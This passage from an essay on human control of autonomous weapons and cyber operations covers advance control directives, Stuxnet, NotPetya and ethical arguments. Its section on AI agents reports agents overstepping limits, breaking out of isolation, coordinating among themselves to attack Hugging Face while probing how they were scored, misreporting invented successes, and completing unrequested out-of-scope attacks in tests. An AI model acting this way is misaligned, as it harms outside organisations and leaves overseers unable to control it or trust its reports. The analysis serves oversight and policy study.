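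There is little public evidence about such reviews in other wars. In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March 2026, say that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders now arrived in minutes. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine uses the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations.

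None of this shows how long people examined a target, how often they rejected a recommendation or how many recommendations were wrong. Software can save hours of collecting and forwarding information without shortening anyone's deliberation, so speed alone doesn't prove that the review was careless.

The reduction in staff may be more worrying. Before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. If control is distributed among many people, as Ekelhof says, replacing most of them with software leaves fewer who might notice that a building is no longer a barracks. But it is unclear how many of the two thousand ever checked for such changes.

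### Command in place of control

If people are bad at supervising machines during an attack, they could make more of the decisions beforehand. This is the idea behind "meaningful human command", which Devitt borrows from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive stating which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, and who is responsible for each of its functions.

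The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, partly by running simulations. In the simulations, they could slow down a system that reacts too fast for anyone to follow and examine its decisions one by one, or speed up a long undersea patrol so that everyone stays awake. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that rescue miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous counter-cyber operations.

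Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the term for a looser arrangement. They build on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, but leave the method to them. They want to treat machines much the same way. They object to live control because it often depends on a radio link an enemy can jam, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive.

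Both proposals give officers time to think and spare them from watching a screen for weeks. Devitt's directive would also leave investigators a document to compare with what happened. She insists that commanders must have all the relevant facts when they sign, since otherwise they cannot be morally responsible for the result. This improves on the moral gambit, in which an officer accepts responsibility for behaviour that nobody could have predicted.

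But Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replies that armed forces can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not depart from the actions they authorised. This helps only in situations that were foreseen when the directive was written.

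Hepworth and colleagues test their version on a fictional case. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to a field hospital in a self-driving vehicle. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

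Hepworth and colleagues see this as the "disciplined initiative" one would want from a human subordinate. However, the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. That is easy to excuse in an ambulance, but a munition that lost its radio link and extended its search area to fulfil the commander's intent would be making the sort of change that the UN draft of December 2025 was meant to prevent. Boulanin and colleagues instead recommend tighter limits from the start if the enemy may jam the link.

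The story is also not evidence that a machine would understand what a commander wants, because Hepworth and colleagues gave their fictional vehicle that ability. They acknowledge that researchers have so far measured only how well humans understand machines, and have not defined what it would mean for a machine to understand its side of the mission.

Automation bias also remains. A commander who has watched a hundred successful simulations may sign a directive as readily as an analyst approves a target. And a directive can only make a weapon respond to what its sensors detect. This matters little for the radar-hunting munition over the exclusion zone, where the small area and the half-hour limit keep events close to what the crew expected. Over the town, a directive could forbid the launch or keep the munition away from a list of known schools, but it could not make the munition hold off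 for a school bus that has just stopped beside the radar, because the sensors would not detect the bus.

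## What human control can mean in a cyber operation

The crew who launch the radar-hunting munition know where it can go and when it will stop. Disabling the same radar with software instead would spare the warship and everyone aboard, but the software may pass through a telephone company's computers on the way, leave copies of itself there and still be running next year. Definitions of meaningful human control rely heavily on limits of area and time, which are much harder to set for code.

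### Why code is harder to control than a missile

A cyberattack usually matters for its effects on whatever depends on the computer it hits, while a bomb matters mostly for what it hits, according to the National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*. If a navy uses software to shut down an enemy radar's computer, it wants to open a gap in the enemy's air defences. If a nearby airport gets its picture of local air traffic from the same computer, the airport loses that picture too. Attackers therefore need to know more about the target than they would for a bombing, and they remain less certain of the result. The National Academies point out that minute details of a computer's configuration can change the outcome.

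Damaging a computer can do more harm than destroying it. An airport whose radar feed goes dead will switch to a backup, but if the feed shows aircraft in slightly wrong positions, the controllers may keep using it.

Many cyberattacks are also reversible. A ministry with good backups can restore its deleted files in a day or two, whereas a bombed ministry needs a new building. This is often an advantage of cyberattacks, but it makes civilian harm harder to estimate, because the same program might disrupt the ministry for a weekend and destroy all the patient records of a small clinic without backups.

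Some programs copy themselves and can spread to networks that nobody intended them to reach. Whoever finds a copy can take it apart and reuse it, which is seldom possible for the target of a missile. Armed forces also share internet providers, cables and commercial software with civilians, so there is rarely an equivalent of the exclusion zone at sea. Humanitarian law obliges states to keep their military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Taking military networks off the internet would help, though few states could do so completely.

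The Phalanx gun has to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could approve the shot, and network defense software may likewise have to block an intrusion before anyone reads the alert. But the Phalanx shoots at the missile itself, so it doesn't have to identify who launched it. A program that strikes back has to identify the source of the attack, which attackers can disguise.

The people who carry out a cyber operation may never see what it does. Hanne Eggen Røislien, who taught at the Norwegian Cyber Defence Academy, asks in openDemocracy's *Thoughts on autonomous weapons systems and meaningful human control of cyber* how people can relate to consequences they do not witness. She also worries that an enemy may already have tampered with the software that operators are about to use, in which case they control something other than what they think.

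### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The terms *use of force* and *attack* are easily confused. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Many governments hold that a cyber operation crosses that line if its scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional force, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. *Attack* is a term from humanitarian law that matters once an armed conflict is under way. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Most of the detailed duties on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to attacks.

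Lawyers agree that code that makes a generator tear itself apart is an attack, but they disagree about code that stops something from working without breaking it. Suppose software wipes the radar's computer and technicians need three days to reinstall everything. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding account of how international law applies to cyber operations, would count a loss of function as damage only if physical parts had to be replaced. Some of them would also count it if the operating system had to be reinstalled. The ICRC takes a broader view and regards any operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict as an attack.

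This hardly matters for the radar, which is a lawful target anyway, but it matters a lot if the computer belongs to a civilian power company. On the narrowest reading, an army could switch that computer off for three days and it would not count as an attack.

Data raise a similar problem. Humanitarian law protects civilian *objects*, and most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data are not objects because they are intangible. On this view, an army could delete a country's pension records without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects, as long as the computers still worked, but burning the same records on paper would break it. Other lawyers and several governments reject this conclusion, and medical data have separate protection. The ICRC has the better argument, that replacing paper with data should not reduce protection, because pensioners lose the same records either way.

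Even on a narrow reading, the protocol requires commanders to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that fall short of an attack. But this duty is general and gives little guidance on what a person must decide or be able to stop.

Governments have not filled the gap, partly because they discuss autonomy and cyber operations in separate meetings. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that UN talks on cyber operations have largely ignored autonomy, and that the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons expressly excluded cyberspace systems. The text that the CCW's expert group adopted in 2026 came out of a debate about physical weapons. It is unclear whether a treaty based on that text would apply to a program that destroys a pumping station.

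### How much control legal scholars ask for

Scholars who write about autonomous cyber capabilities mostly accept that armed forces could use them lawfully in some conditions. Their main worry is that distinction and proportionality require judgements about particular situations, and that software cannot yet make those judgements. The debate is largely hypothetical, because no state has publicly acknowledged using such a capability in an armed conflict.

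People can make some of those judgements in advance. A commander can choose a military target, have lawyers check it, estimate the harm to civilians and have programmers write these decisions into the software. This may be enough if technical data identify the target reliably, its network seldom changes and has no connection to civilian ones, and the program stops in cases of doubt. Few operations meet all these conditions. For the rest, a common proposal is that a person should control the program while it runs, to a degree that depends on the context.

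A cyber operation needs less human supervision when the program follows fixed instructions rather than learning, when the network is stable rather than changing, and when the attack is planned against a checked target rather than launched as an unplanned response. In a planned attack, the person watching mainly has to notice whether the target or the expected harm to civilians has changed, and cancel if necessary. If a defensive program strikes back at an attacker nobody expected, no human has judged that target, so a person has to be in control throughout.

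The last case is also the one in which people are least able to keep up. Supporters of the proposal concede that human control counts as a precaution only when it reduces the risk of harm, and someone with two seconds to approve a counterattack can do little to reduce it. If a person must judge the target and the program cannot wait for that judgment, the program should not strike back, though it can still block the intrusion.

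Some scholars treat human control as one part of a wider duty of care, which requires states to do what they reasonably can to prevent violations throughout the software's life. States should train the people who use it, keep technical and legal advisers available, supervise the companies that develop it, and monitor how other governments use software supplied to them. They should also conduct a weapons review if the software is a weapon. However, a review covers only the version that the lawyers and engineers examined, and a program may change every week.

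Some ethical objections to autonomous weapons are weaker when applied to cyber operations, and others are stronger. The demand for a human moral agent matters a great deal if a program chooses a person to kill, but it is hard to see how it insults anyone's dignity when a program rather than a person switches off a server. The objection that governments ought to decide for themselves whether to use force against another state is stronger for code than for missiles, because a program that can strike back across a border may make that decision. An automatic counterattack could begin a conflict between states at peace, whereas a sentry gun that fires wrongly does so in a place that is already dangerous.

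### Where people can exercise control

Since so much depends on context, it helps to break control into things an inspector could check. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, make recommendations for state hacking in general, including espionage. Their advice and the legal literature suggest seven points at which people can exercise control:

- They choose the target, and also the computers that the operation passes through. Russian state hackers have gone through medical devices when something less dangerous would have done.
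- They set the conditions under which the harmful part of the program activates, such as the presence of one type of equipment.
- They limit where the program can spread and how many copies it can make.
- They give it an expiry date.
- They monitor it while it runs, and keep logs that somebody else can review.
- They keep a means of recall, so that they can stop the program after releasing it.
- They approve each escalation, for example from exploring a network to copying files, and from copying files to destroying them.

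People settle the first four before release. The other three usually need a connection to the program, which may not be available on an important military network. A jammed radio link creates the same problem, and code that has to work alone likewise needs tighter limits from the start.

None of these measures helps much if the program doesn't do what its makers expect. Adams and colleagues therefore want states to test their tools on imitation networks first, and to require political authorisation so that leaders know what their hackers are doing.

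Control over a cyber operation includes what people leave behind when they finish, and the number of computers the operation reaches is a poor measure of it. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in late 2020, Russian hackers gained access to thousands of organisations through a software product. They disabled nearly all of that access without using it and concentrated on a few targets. The Chinese operatives who broke into Microsoft Exchange servers soon afterwards left backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find, protected by passwords that criminals could easily guess. Adams and colleagues regard the Russian operation as the more responsible of the two, though both were unwelcome espionage.

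### Defence at home and attack abroad

An automated defence inside one's own network easily meets most of these conditions. A firewall filters traffic automatically, and nobody thinks a human should approve each decision. The owner knows the network, can watch the program and can switch it off. If it blocks something harmless, the harm falls mainly on people the owner answers to, and someone can usually undo the block within minutes. The Australian Army Research Centre sees no problem in international law with such defences, because they cause no effects in another state.

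Defensive software can do damage without touching a foreign network. For example, a program that cuts off every suspicious computer in a military hospital could hurt patients. There is a good case for letting software block traffic and isolate computers on its own in most places, and for having people list beforehand the machines it may not disconnect.

An offensive tool operates on a network that its users don't own and may know only from espionage. They may be unable to watch the tool work, and mistakes harm strangers. But its makers usually build it for a particular operation, so they can study the target for months and decide in advance which effects are acceptable. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that this makes an offensive tool easier to use lawfully than a defensive program that automatically strikes back.

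Its example is an imaginary program called Chaos, which protects the government networks of state A. When hackers in state B attack, Chaos first blocks the traffic, which is lawful. When blocking fails, it traces the source, which few governments would consider a violation of B's sovereignty. Then it disrupts the computers in B, which probably is a violation. If Chaos causes serious physical damage there, A has probably used force unlawfully unless it was acting in self-defence.

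To know whether it was, Chaos would have to establish several things:

1. State B is responsible for the operation, both in fact and in law.
2. The operation was grave enough to be an "armed attack", the threshold for self-defence.
3. Nothing short of force would stop it.
4. The planned response is proportionate.

Programmers can turn parts of this into code, such as a threshold of damage, but not the diplomatic alternatives or the political meaning of a response. If the hackers make their attack appear to come from state C, Chaos may hit a country that had nothing to do with it. Lack of intent would not excuse this, because a state can use force unlawfully without meaning to.

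The scenario also shows where to put the human decision. Chaos can block traffic at machine speed and wait for a person's approval before it does anything disruptive abroad. Waiting does little harm if blocking works but may do a great deal if it fails. Some governments will be tempted to let the software act without approval in that situation, even though that is when a wrong decision is most likely to start a war.

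### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows how much people can decide before release. This malicious program, reportedly American and Israeli, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the makers had to put everything the program would need into the code and rely on it to reach those computers on its own.

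Stuxnet's designers chose the target carefully. The harmful part of the code activated only where it found the equipment and configuration used at Natanz, and nobody has reported physical damage anywhere else. Stuxnet also had an end date, 24 June 2012, after which it stopped spreading.

Stuxnet nevertheless spread to about 100,000 computers by 29 September 2010, according to the security company Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*. About 60% of them were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere, and Symantec had seen infected addresses in more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted the attackers' servers.

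The infections seem to have started in very few places. Symantec examined a sample of about 12,000 and traced them to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The program then spread beyond these organisations, probably because they worked with others. One version, from March 2010, accounted for 69% of the sample.

The makers had tried to limit the spread by having each copy on a USB stick delete itself after infecting three computers. This slowed the program but didn't contain it, because each newly infected computer could infect other sticks. If every computer passed the program to one stick, and every stick to three more computers, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 infections. The end date also did little to limit the spread, because it fell three years after the earliest of these versions and about two years after the discovery, when the program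 had long since spread around the world.

Stuxnet's makers tightly controlled what it destroyed but only loosely controlled where it spread. How much the spread matters depends partly on which view of the law one applies. France and Iran hold that merely penetrating a country's systems violates its sovereignty, so on their view Stuxnet would have violated the sovereignty of many of the 155 countries it reached. New Zealand would not consider the spread alone a violation. Under either view, thousands of organisations had to clean their computers, and anyone who obtained a copy of the program could study how it worked.

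Many lawyers think Stuxnet would have satisfied the rules on distinction and proportionality had they applied, but it is disputed whether there was an armed conflict. Stuxnet compares favourably with an air strike on Natanz, and George Lucas argues that using such weapons can be obligatory. But few operations will have a target with such unusual equipment. A program could not identify an ordinary office server by its hardware, because a great many other servers have the same hardware.

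### NotPetya

Attackers released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Like ransomware, it locked victims' files and demanded payment, but paying didn't bring the files back. The American and British governments concluded in 2018 that the Russian military had built it to disrupt Ukraine. Russia denied this.

The program damaged the computers it reached regardless of who owned them. It spread from Ukrainian offices into the worldwide networks of companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania and hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The White House put the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars.

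| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | One enrichment plant | Users of a common Ukrainian accounting program |
| Conditions for activation | Specific industrial equipment | None that confined the damage to chosen victims |
| Limits on spread | Three computers per USB stick | No effective limit |
| Expiry date | 24 June 2012 | None publicly known |
| Monitoring | Only of computers that could reach the internet | None publicly known |
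| Recall | Updates possible, but not reliably inside the plant | None publicly known |
| Approval of each escalation | None once inside the plant | None after release |

Neither program had a human in the loop when it did its damage, so they differ almost entirely in what people decided beforehand. Requiring an operator to approve the release of NotPetya would not have made it any safer, since somebody presumably did approve it.

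The attackers may have expected the spread and not cared. In that case they are to blame, and there is no responsibility gap. The harm to the victims is the same whether or not anyone expected the spread, which is a reason to require limits on how far an attack can spread.

NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyber operations on record, also shows that the narrow definition of an attack leaves out too much. Maersk's chairman said that the company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. If a machine counts as damaged only when someone has to replace physical parts, most of these were not damaged, and the rules on attacks would hardly apply to NotPetya, even though Russia and Ukraine were arguably already in an armed conflict.

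### What AI agents have changed

Stuxnet followed instructions that analysts could eventually read. An AI agent, a program built on a model, receives a goal, then plans and carries out the steps by itself. The Australian Army Research Centre imagines an "AI Stuxnet" told only to disrupt the centrifuges' computers. The state that released it would be just as responsible for its effects but would know less about what they might be.

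In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent for espionage against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. These people decided, for instance, whether to move from exploring a target to breaking in, and which data to take.

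This was spying in peacetime, so the law on attacks did not apply. The hackers approved each escalation themselves, and in that respect had more control than the makers of Stuxnet. Between approvals, however, the agent worked faster than anyone could follow. It also sometimes reported successes it had not had, so the people approving the next step could have been relying on invented results. These details come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check the percentages.

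In 2026, during tests at AI companies, agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, and companies and people outside the tests suffered real intrusions. None of these cases was a military operation.

The largest took place from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

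Several points of control failed here. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target or approved the escalation, and the isolation did not hold. Monitoring was so poor that Hugging Face announced the attack four days before the operator recognised its part in it. With a delay this long in a war, a government could attack another and sincerely deny it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest case was in April. One of the models released a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Stuxnet reached far more systems, but its makers intended to release a program that spread, whereas Anthropic had no such intention.

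The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures don't show how often the public version would do the same, but an armed force that wanted an agent for offensive operations would presumably also want one without those safeguards.

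This complicates advice from Adams and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases, because it can recognise its surroundings and avoid prohibited targets. Stuxnet supports their claim. But an agent that understands a network well enough to avoid a hospital can also use that understanding to get around a restriction. A smarter agent is safer only if it keeps to its limits, and in the simulation the newer model broke them more often.

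A commander could tell an agent which computers it may attack, but after these tests nobody should rely on an instruction to limit it. The agent's connections and passwords would have to be restricted so that it couldn't reach other computers, and somebody would have to test those barriers against an agent that is trying to get past them. The barriers might still fail, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to be isolated. A commander who has no independent way to see what the agent is doing and cut it off does not have enough control to launch it against a network that civilians share.

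## Three things people mean by "ethics"

People who object to giving a weapon or a program so much freedom often call it unethical. George Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, came to think that people in the debate used this word in incompatible senses without noticing, which led to "frequent and virtually hopeless equivocation". Some mean an *intuition* about right conduct, which may be personal or cultural. Others call a weapon ethical if using it leads to good *outcomes*, and still others mean only that it complies with the *law*. Lucas added that many scientists, engineers and soldiers regarded people who raised ethical concerns as ignorant Luddites.

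Lucas offers this as his own impression and gives no example of anyone making the mistake, but it is easy to construct one.

### One sentence, three kinds of evidence

Take the sentence "letting a machine choose whom to kill is unethical". Suppose an army wants to buy a sentry gun that detects armed people near a border post and shoots them without human approval.

| Sense | What the sentence claims | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
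|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | People judge this kind of killing to be wrong | Most people object, even after they learn how the gun works | Most people don't object, or stop objecting once they understand it |
| Outcomes | The gun does more harm than the alternatives | It kills more civilians than human guards would, or makes border clashes more frequent | It kills fewer civilians and has no worse effects elsewhere |
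| Law | Using the gun is illegal | A treaty bans it, or it cannot tell a soldier from an armed shepherd | A careful weapons review finds that the army can use it lawfully at this post |

Suppose tests show that the gun would shoot two civilians in ten thousand encounters, and that human guards would shoot five. If the sentence is about outcomes, this is strong evidence against it. A lawyer would want the figures too, but they don't settle whether the gun is legal, since it may still be unable to recognise a surrendering soldier. Someone who simply feels that a machine shouldn't do this can accept the figures and still feel that way.

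Polls measure what people think about autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) cites a 2017 survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which opposition ranged from 31% in India to 69% in Russia. These results don't show how many shepherds the gun would shoot, and the difference in opinion doesn't make the gun legal in India and illegal in Russia.

If the CCW's parties banned such guns in 2028, the sentence would become true in the legal sense for every state that joined the ban, although the gun and its victims would be the same as before. People who campaign for a ban must therefore mean more than that a weapon is illegal. When the ICRC called for a ban on blinding lasers, it appealed to the "conscience of humanity", and a CCW protocol banned them in 1995.

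### How an argument goes wrong

An opponent of the sentry gun might argue as follows:

1. Letting a machine choose whom to kill is unethical, as polls in many countries show.
2. Unethical weapons cause needless civilian deaths.
3. Therefore, banning the sentry gun would save civilian lives.

The polls support the first premise only if "unethical" means that people find the weapon wrong, while the second premise is plausible only if it means that the weapon has bad outcomes. Each premise may be true in its own sense while the conclusion is false. Given the test results above, a ban would lead to three more civilian deaths in every ten thousand encounters, however much people dislike the gun. The opponent needs a further premise, that people's dislike of a weapon is a reliable sign of the harm it will do. That might be true, but it needs its own evidence.

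Supporters of the gun can make a similar mistake. Suppose the army's lawyers find that the gun complies with the law of war, and a minister announces that it is therefore ethical and the objections have been answered. The lawyers have answered only the legal objection. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, describes the ability to follow the laws of war as arguably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for the morally acceptable use of such weapons. The ICRC also warns against reducing the debate to legal compliance, because ethical concerns about a new technology can go beyond what the law covers.

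"Hopeless" seems too strong, though, because anyone can expose the gap in the argument by asking the opponent or the minister what they mean by "ethical".

### Robots, computer code and the just war tradition

Lucas also wrote in 2013 that robotics had produced "tremendous ethical debate but little in the way of jurisprudence", whereas lawyers had dominated the discussion of cyber conflict and ethicists had only recently joined it. He credits the philosopher Randall Dipert with the first article by an ethicist on cyber warfare.

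Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, concluded that cyber war was "almost entirely unaddressed by the traditional morality and laws of war". Just war theory, which covers when a country may go to war and how it may fight, takes an invasion by armed soldiers as its model of aggression. A cyberattack sends no soldiers across a border, and it can cripple an economy without killing anyone or breaking anything. The victim may not know who did it, and Dipert thought most theorists had ignored how sure a country must be before it strikes back. He found that the major ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's, "cast so little light" on these problems, and that vague notions such as harm and well-being helped more.

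Dipert nevertheless proposed conditions that would together justify a counterattack:

- the original attack was unjust and substantial;
- it is overwhelmingly likely that a government ordered or permitted it at the highest level;
- the victim had taken reasonable precautions;
- the response is commensurate with the damage, or the minimum needed to stop continuing attacks.

Dipert's audiences disliked the requirement to take precautions, since we don't normally ask whether a bombed country had built enough shelters. He defends it by comparing the internet to a polluted lake. Someone who drinks the water untreated and falls ill is partly to blame, even if another person polluted it on purpose. But he says a court would probably still find against the polluter and only reduce the damages. By that analogy, a careless victim of a cyberattack should respond more mildly but would not lose the right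 to respond.

In *‘Cyberation’ and Just War Doctrine*, James Cook (2010), a philosopher at the US Air Force Academy, accused Dipert of biasing the argument by defining cyber war as mostly harmless, which makes a theory about destruction seem not to apply to it. Cook argues that just war theory judges the effects of an attack and cares little about the means. If code blinds part of a country's early-warning system, the country may have to respond with bombs, for the same reasons as if a missile had done it. Most flights have nothing to do with war either, but nobody concludes that the theory doesn't apply to bombers. *Cyberwar and just war theory* likewise argues that cyber war calls for new applications of the theory but not a new theory.

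Cook has the stronger general argument. Dipert treats two of his five moral questions as easy: whether a country may ever answer a conventional attack with a cyberattack, and whether it may ever answer a cyberattack with one. He also says that analogy is the only useful way to think about the strange entities involved in cyber war. Lucas, who cites him as an opponent, recommends analogy too. Bringsjord and Licato go further than Dipert and argue that no analogy can carry just war theory over to cyber war. *Not Just Cyberwarfare* (2015) accepts this but holds that the argument applies equally to today's conventional wars, which would mean that cyber war is not a special case.

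Dipert was right about a narrower point, that the Geneva protocol protects civilian *objects* but not their functioning. Lawyers still argue over this gap. Cook's version of the theory doesn't easily handle an attack that only stops something from working, because its criterion is "destruction or imminent destruction". Mariarosaria Taddeo, in *What Ethics Has to Do with the Regulation of Cyberwarfare*, also expects that extending existing law to cyber war will eventually leave a gap.

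Lucas's contrast no longer holds. Philosophers now write about cyber war, and lawyers and diplomats have worked on autonomous weapons for years. They even removed ethical considerations from the text of September 2026. The law on cyber conflict was also less developed than it looked in 2013, because much of it consisted of experts' opinions on how old rules apply.

### Duties that don't depend on results or law

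Lucas's list leaves out people who say that we owe something to those the sentry gun might shoot, regardless of how often it errs or whether it is legal. Philosophers call this view *deontological*, or duty-based. The ICRC argued this way in its 2018 report, after a meeting with philosophers, technical experts and campaigners. It focused mainly on objections that would still apply if the technology became very good, since nobody can predict how good it will become. It based the need for human control on agency, responsibility and dignity.

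*Agency* requires a direct connection between a person's intention and the consequences of a specific attack. The ICRC does not consider it enough that humans developed the weapon and switched it on. An officer who orders an immediate strike on an armoured vehicle at a particular street corner intends a specific attack. On this view, the crew who launch the radar-hunting munition do not, because they do not know which radar it will hit, or where or when.

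*Responsibility* requires people to be able to justify an attack as well as explain what caused it. If the sentry gun shoots a soldier, an engineer can explain that the soldier matched the target description, but that doesn't justify killing him. A guard who saw the same soldier might have held fire even though the law permitted the shot. The ICRC's concern for *dignity* is that how people die matters as well as whether they die.

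These grounds do not depend on outcomes or law. The ICRC says a weapon could be objectionable even if it were highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants, and it extends its concern to people who are lawful targets. The ICRC thought its objections might rule out all autonomous weapons that target people.

If "unethical" means that the gun violates a duty, we have to ask who decided what, and whether the supposed duty is consistent with what we accept elsewhere. Neither the test results nor the survey answers these questions. An officer who bombs a barracks doesn't choose which soldiers die. If this is acceptable, there can't be a duty to choose each victim. The ICRC could answer that the officer chose the building and the moment. But an officer who switches on the sentry gun at one gate for ten minutes has chosen the place and very nearly the moment. The ICRC admits that it is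 an open question how close the connection between intention and consequences must be.

Tamburrini (2017), in *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarises a duty-based argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro:

1. A decision to kill someone is morally justified only if it is not arbitrary.
2. A decision to kill is non-arbitrary only if it involves human control and conscientious evaluation.
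3. Killings by autonomous weapons do not meet this requirement.
4. Therefore, using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unjustified.

The word "arbitrary" may change its meaning here, much as "unethical" did in the argument about the polls. Nearly everyone agrees that killing without a good reason is wrong. But the gun doesn't shoot at random, and there may be a good reason to shoot the people it selects. Those killings all count as arbitrary only if the word means that no person considered the individual case. In that sense, it is no longer obvious that the first premise is true, and Asaro's supporters have to argue for it.

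A duty can also conflict with good outcomes. Supporters of autonomous weapons claim these weapons may kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The ICRC replies that such claims are contentious without evidence and depend on context, whereas the loss of dignity is a universal concern. However, a universal concern does not necessarily outweigh one that depends on context.

Tamburrini takes the clearer position that duties always have priority, and that outcomes decide only where duties give no guidance, for example when autonomous weapons fight each other or attack infrastructure with nobody inside. He justifies this by saying that human dignity, protection of the innocent and human responsibility are foundational values of international law. Their place in international law shows that states have endorsed these values, but not that the values outweigh any number of lives.

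Someone who claims such a duty has to give a reason, and others can test it against cases such as the barracks. That makes these duties more than intuitions, though Lucas might disagree, and many people probably do come to believe in them by intuition. Lucas himself relies on duties when he writes that "we owe" our own soldiers as little risk as possible.

### What a profession asks of its members

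Suppose an engineer finds that the sentry gun mistakes walking sticks for rifles in heavy rain, and leaves this out of her test report. The army happens to use the gun only in a desert, so nobody gets hurt. The public never hears about the fault, and no law requires her to report it. She has still failed in her duty as an engineer. Someone who judges by expected outcomes could object to the risk she took, but her colleagues would object because people rely on engineers to report such faults.

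This sense is also missing from Lucas's 2013 list, although he already wanted the people who develop and use these technologies to agree on good practice. In *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2023) addresses it directly, discussing the norms of engineering, the military and medicine, which oblige members of these professions to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence.

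Professions may disagree about their duties, however. *Taming the Killer Robot* reports that companies and military institutions both see a need for codes of ethics in research, but that it is unclear whether the same norms should govern civilian and military work on AI. Companies have also been reluctant to set strict standards for when they may take part in military projects. The engineer's code may therefore require her to report the problem with the walking sticks but give no guidance on whether she should be building the gun.

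## Ethics as moral intuition

Many people who object to autonomous sentry guns have never read a treaty or a code of professional ethics. They feel that a machine should not decide to kill someone, and they would still object if nobody could identify any harm the guns had done.

### A moral red line

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to governments to start negotiating a treaty. In the text the ICRC published, they warn that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". UN Geneva (2026) reports that a UN disarmament official used a stronger phrase, "morally repugnant", at a press briefing that day to describe what Guterres had long said about autonomous weapons. That phrase isn't in the appeal.

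The ICRC still wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told the same briefing that there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had yet used a fully autonomous weapon to target people, though autonomous defensive weapons on ships have caused casualties among combatants.

So the intuition rules out the sentry gun but probably not the radar-hunting munition, although the munition may well kill more people. This is hard to explain if the objection is simply that a machine's choice leads to someone's death. It makes more sense if the objection is to making a person the target, because the munition targets a radar and would hit it even if nobody were aboard.

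Guterres and Spoljaric give other reasons. They expect delay to cost lives and to make it harder to establish who is responsible for errors, a concern known as the responsibility gap. But calling something a red line usually means that we must not cross it even for a good result, and that claim needs its own support.

### How public conscience entered the law

Moral feelings have some standing in the law of war because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. The Hague peace conference of 1899 adopted it after delegates failed to agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Under a modern version in Additional Protocol I, where no treaty rule applies, civilians and combatants are still protected by principles of international law that come from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

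Campaigners argue that widespread opposition to autonomous weapons shows what public conscience dictates. Whether this could make the weapons illegal depends on how one reads the clause, and lawyers have read it in at least three ways:

- It only reminds states that customary law still applies where treaties are silent.
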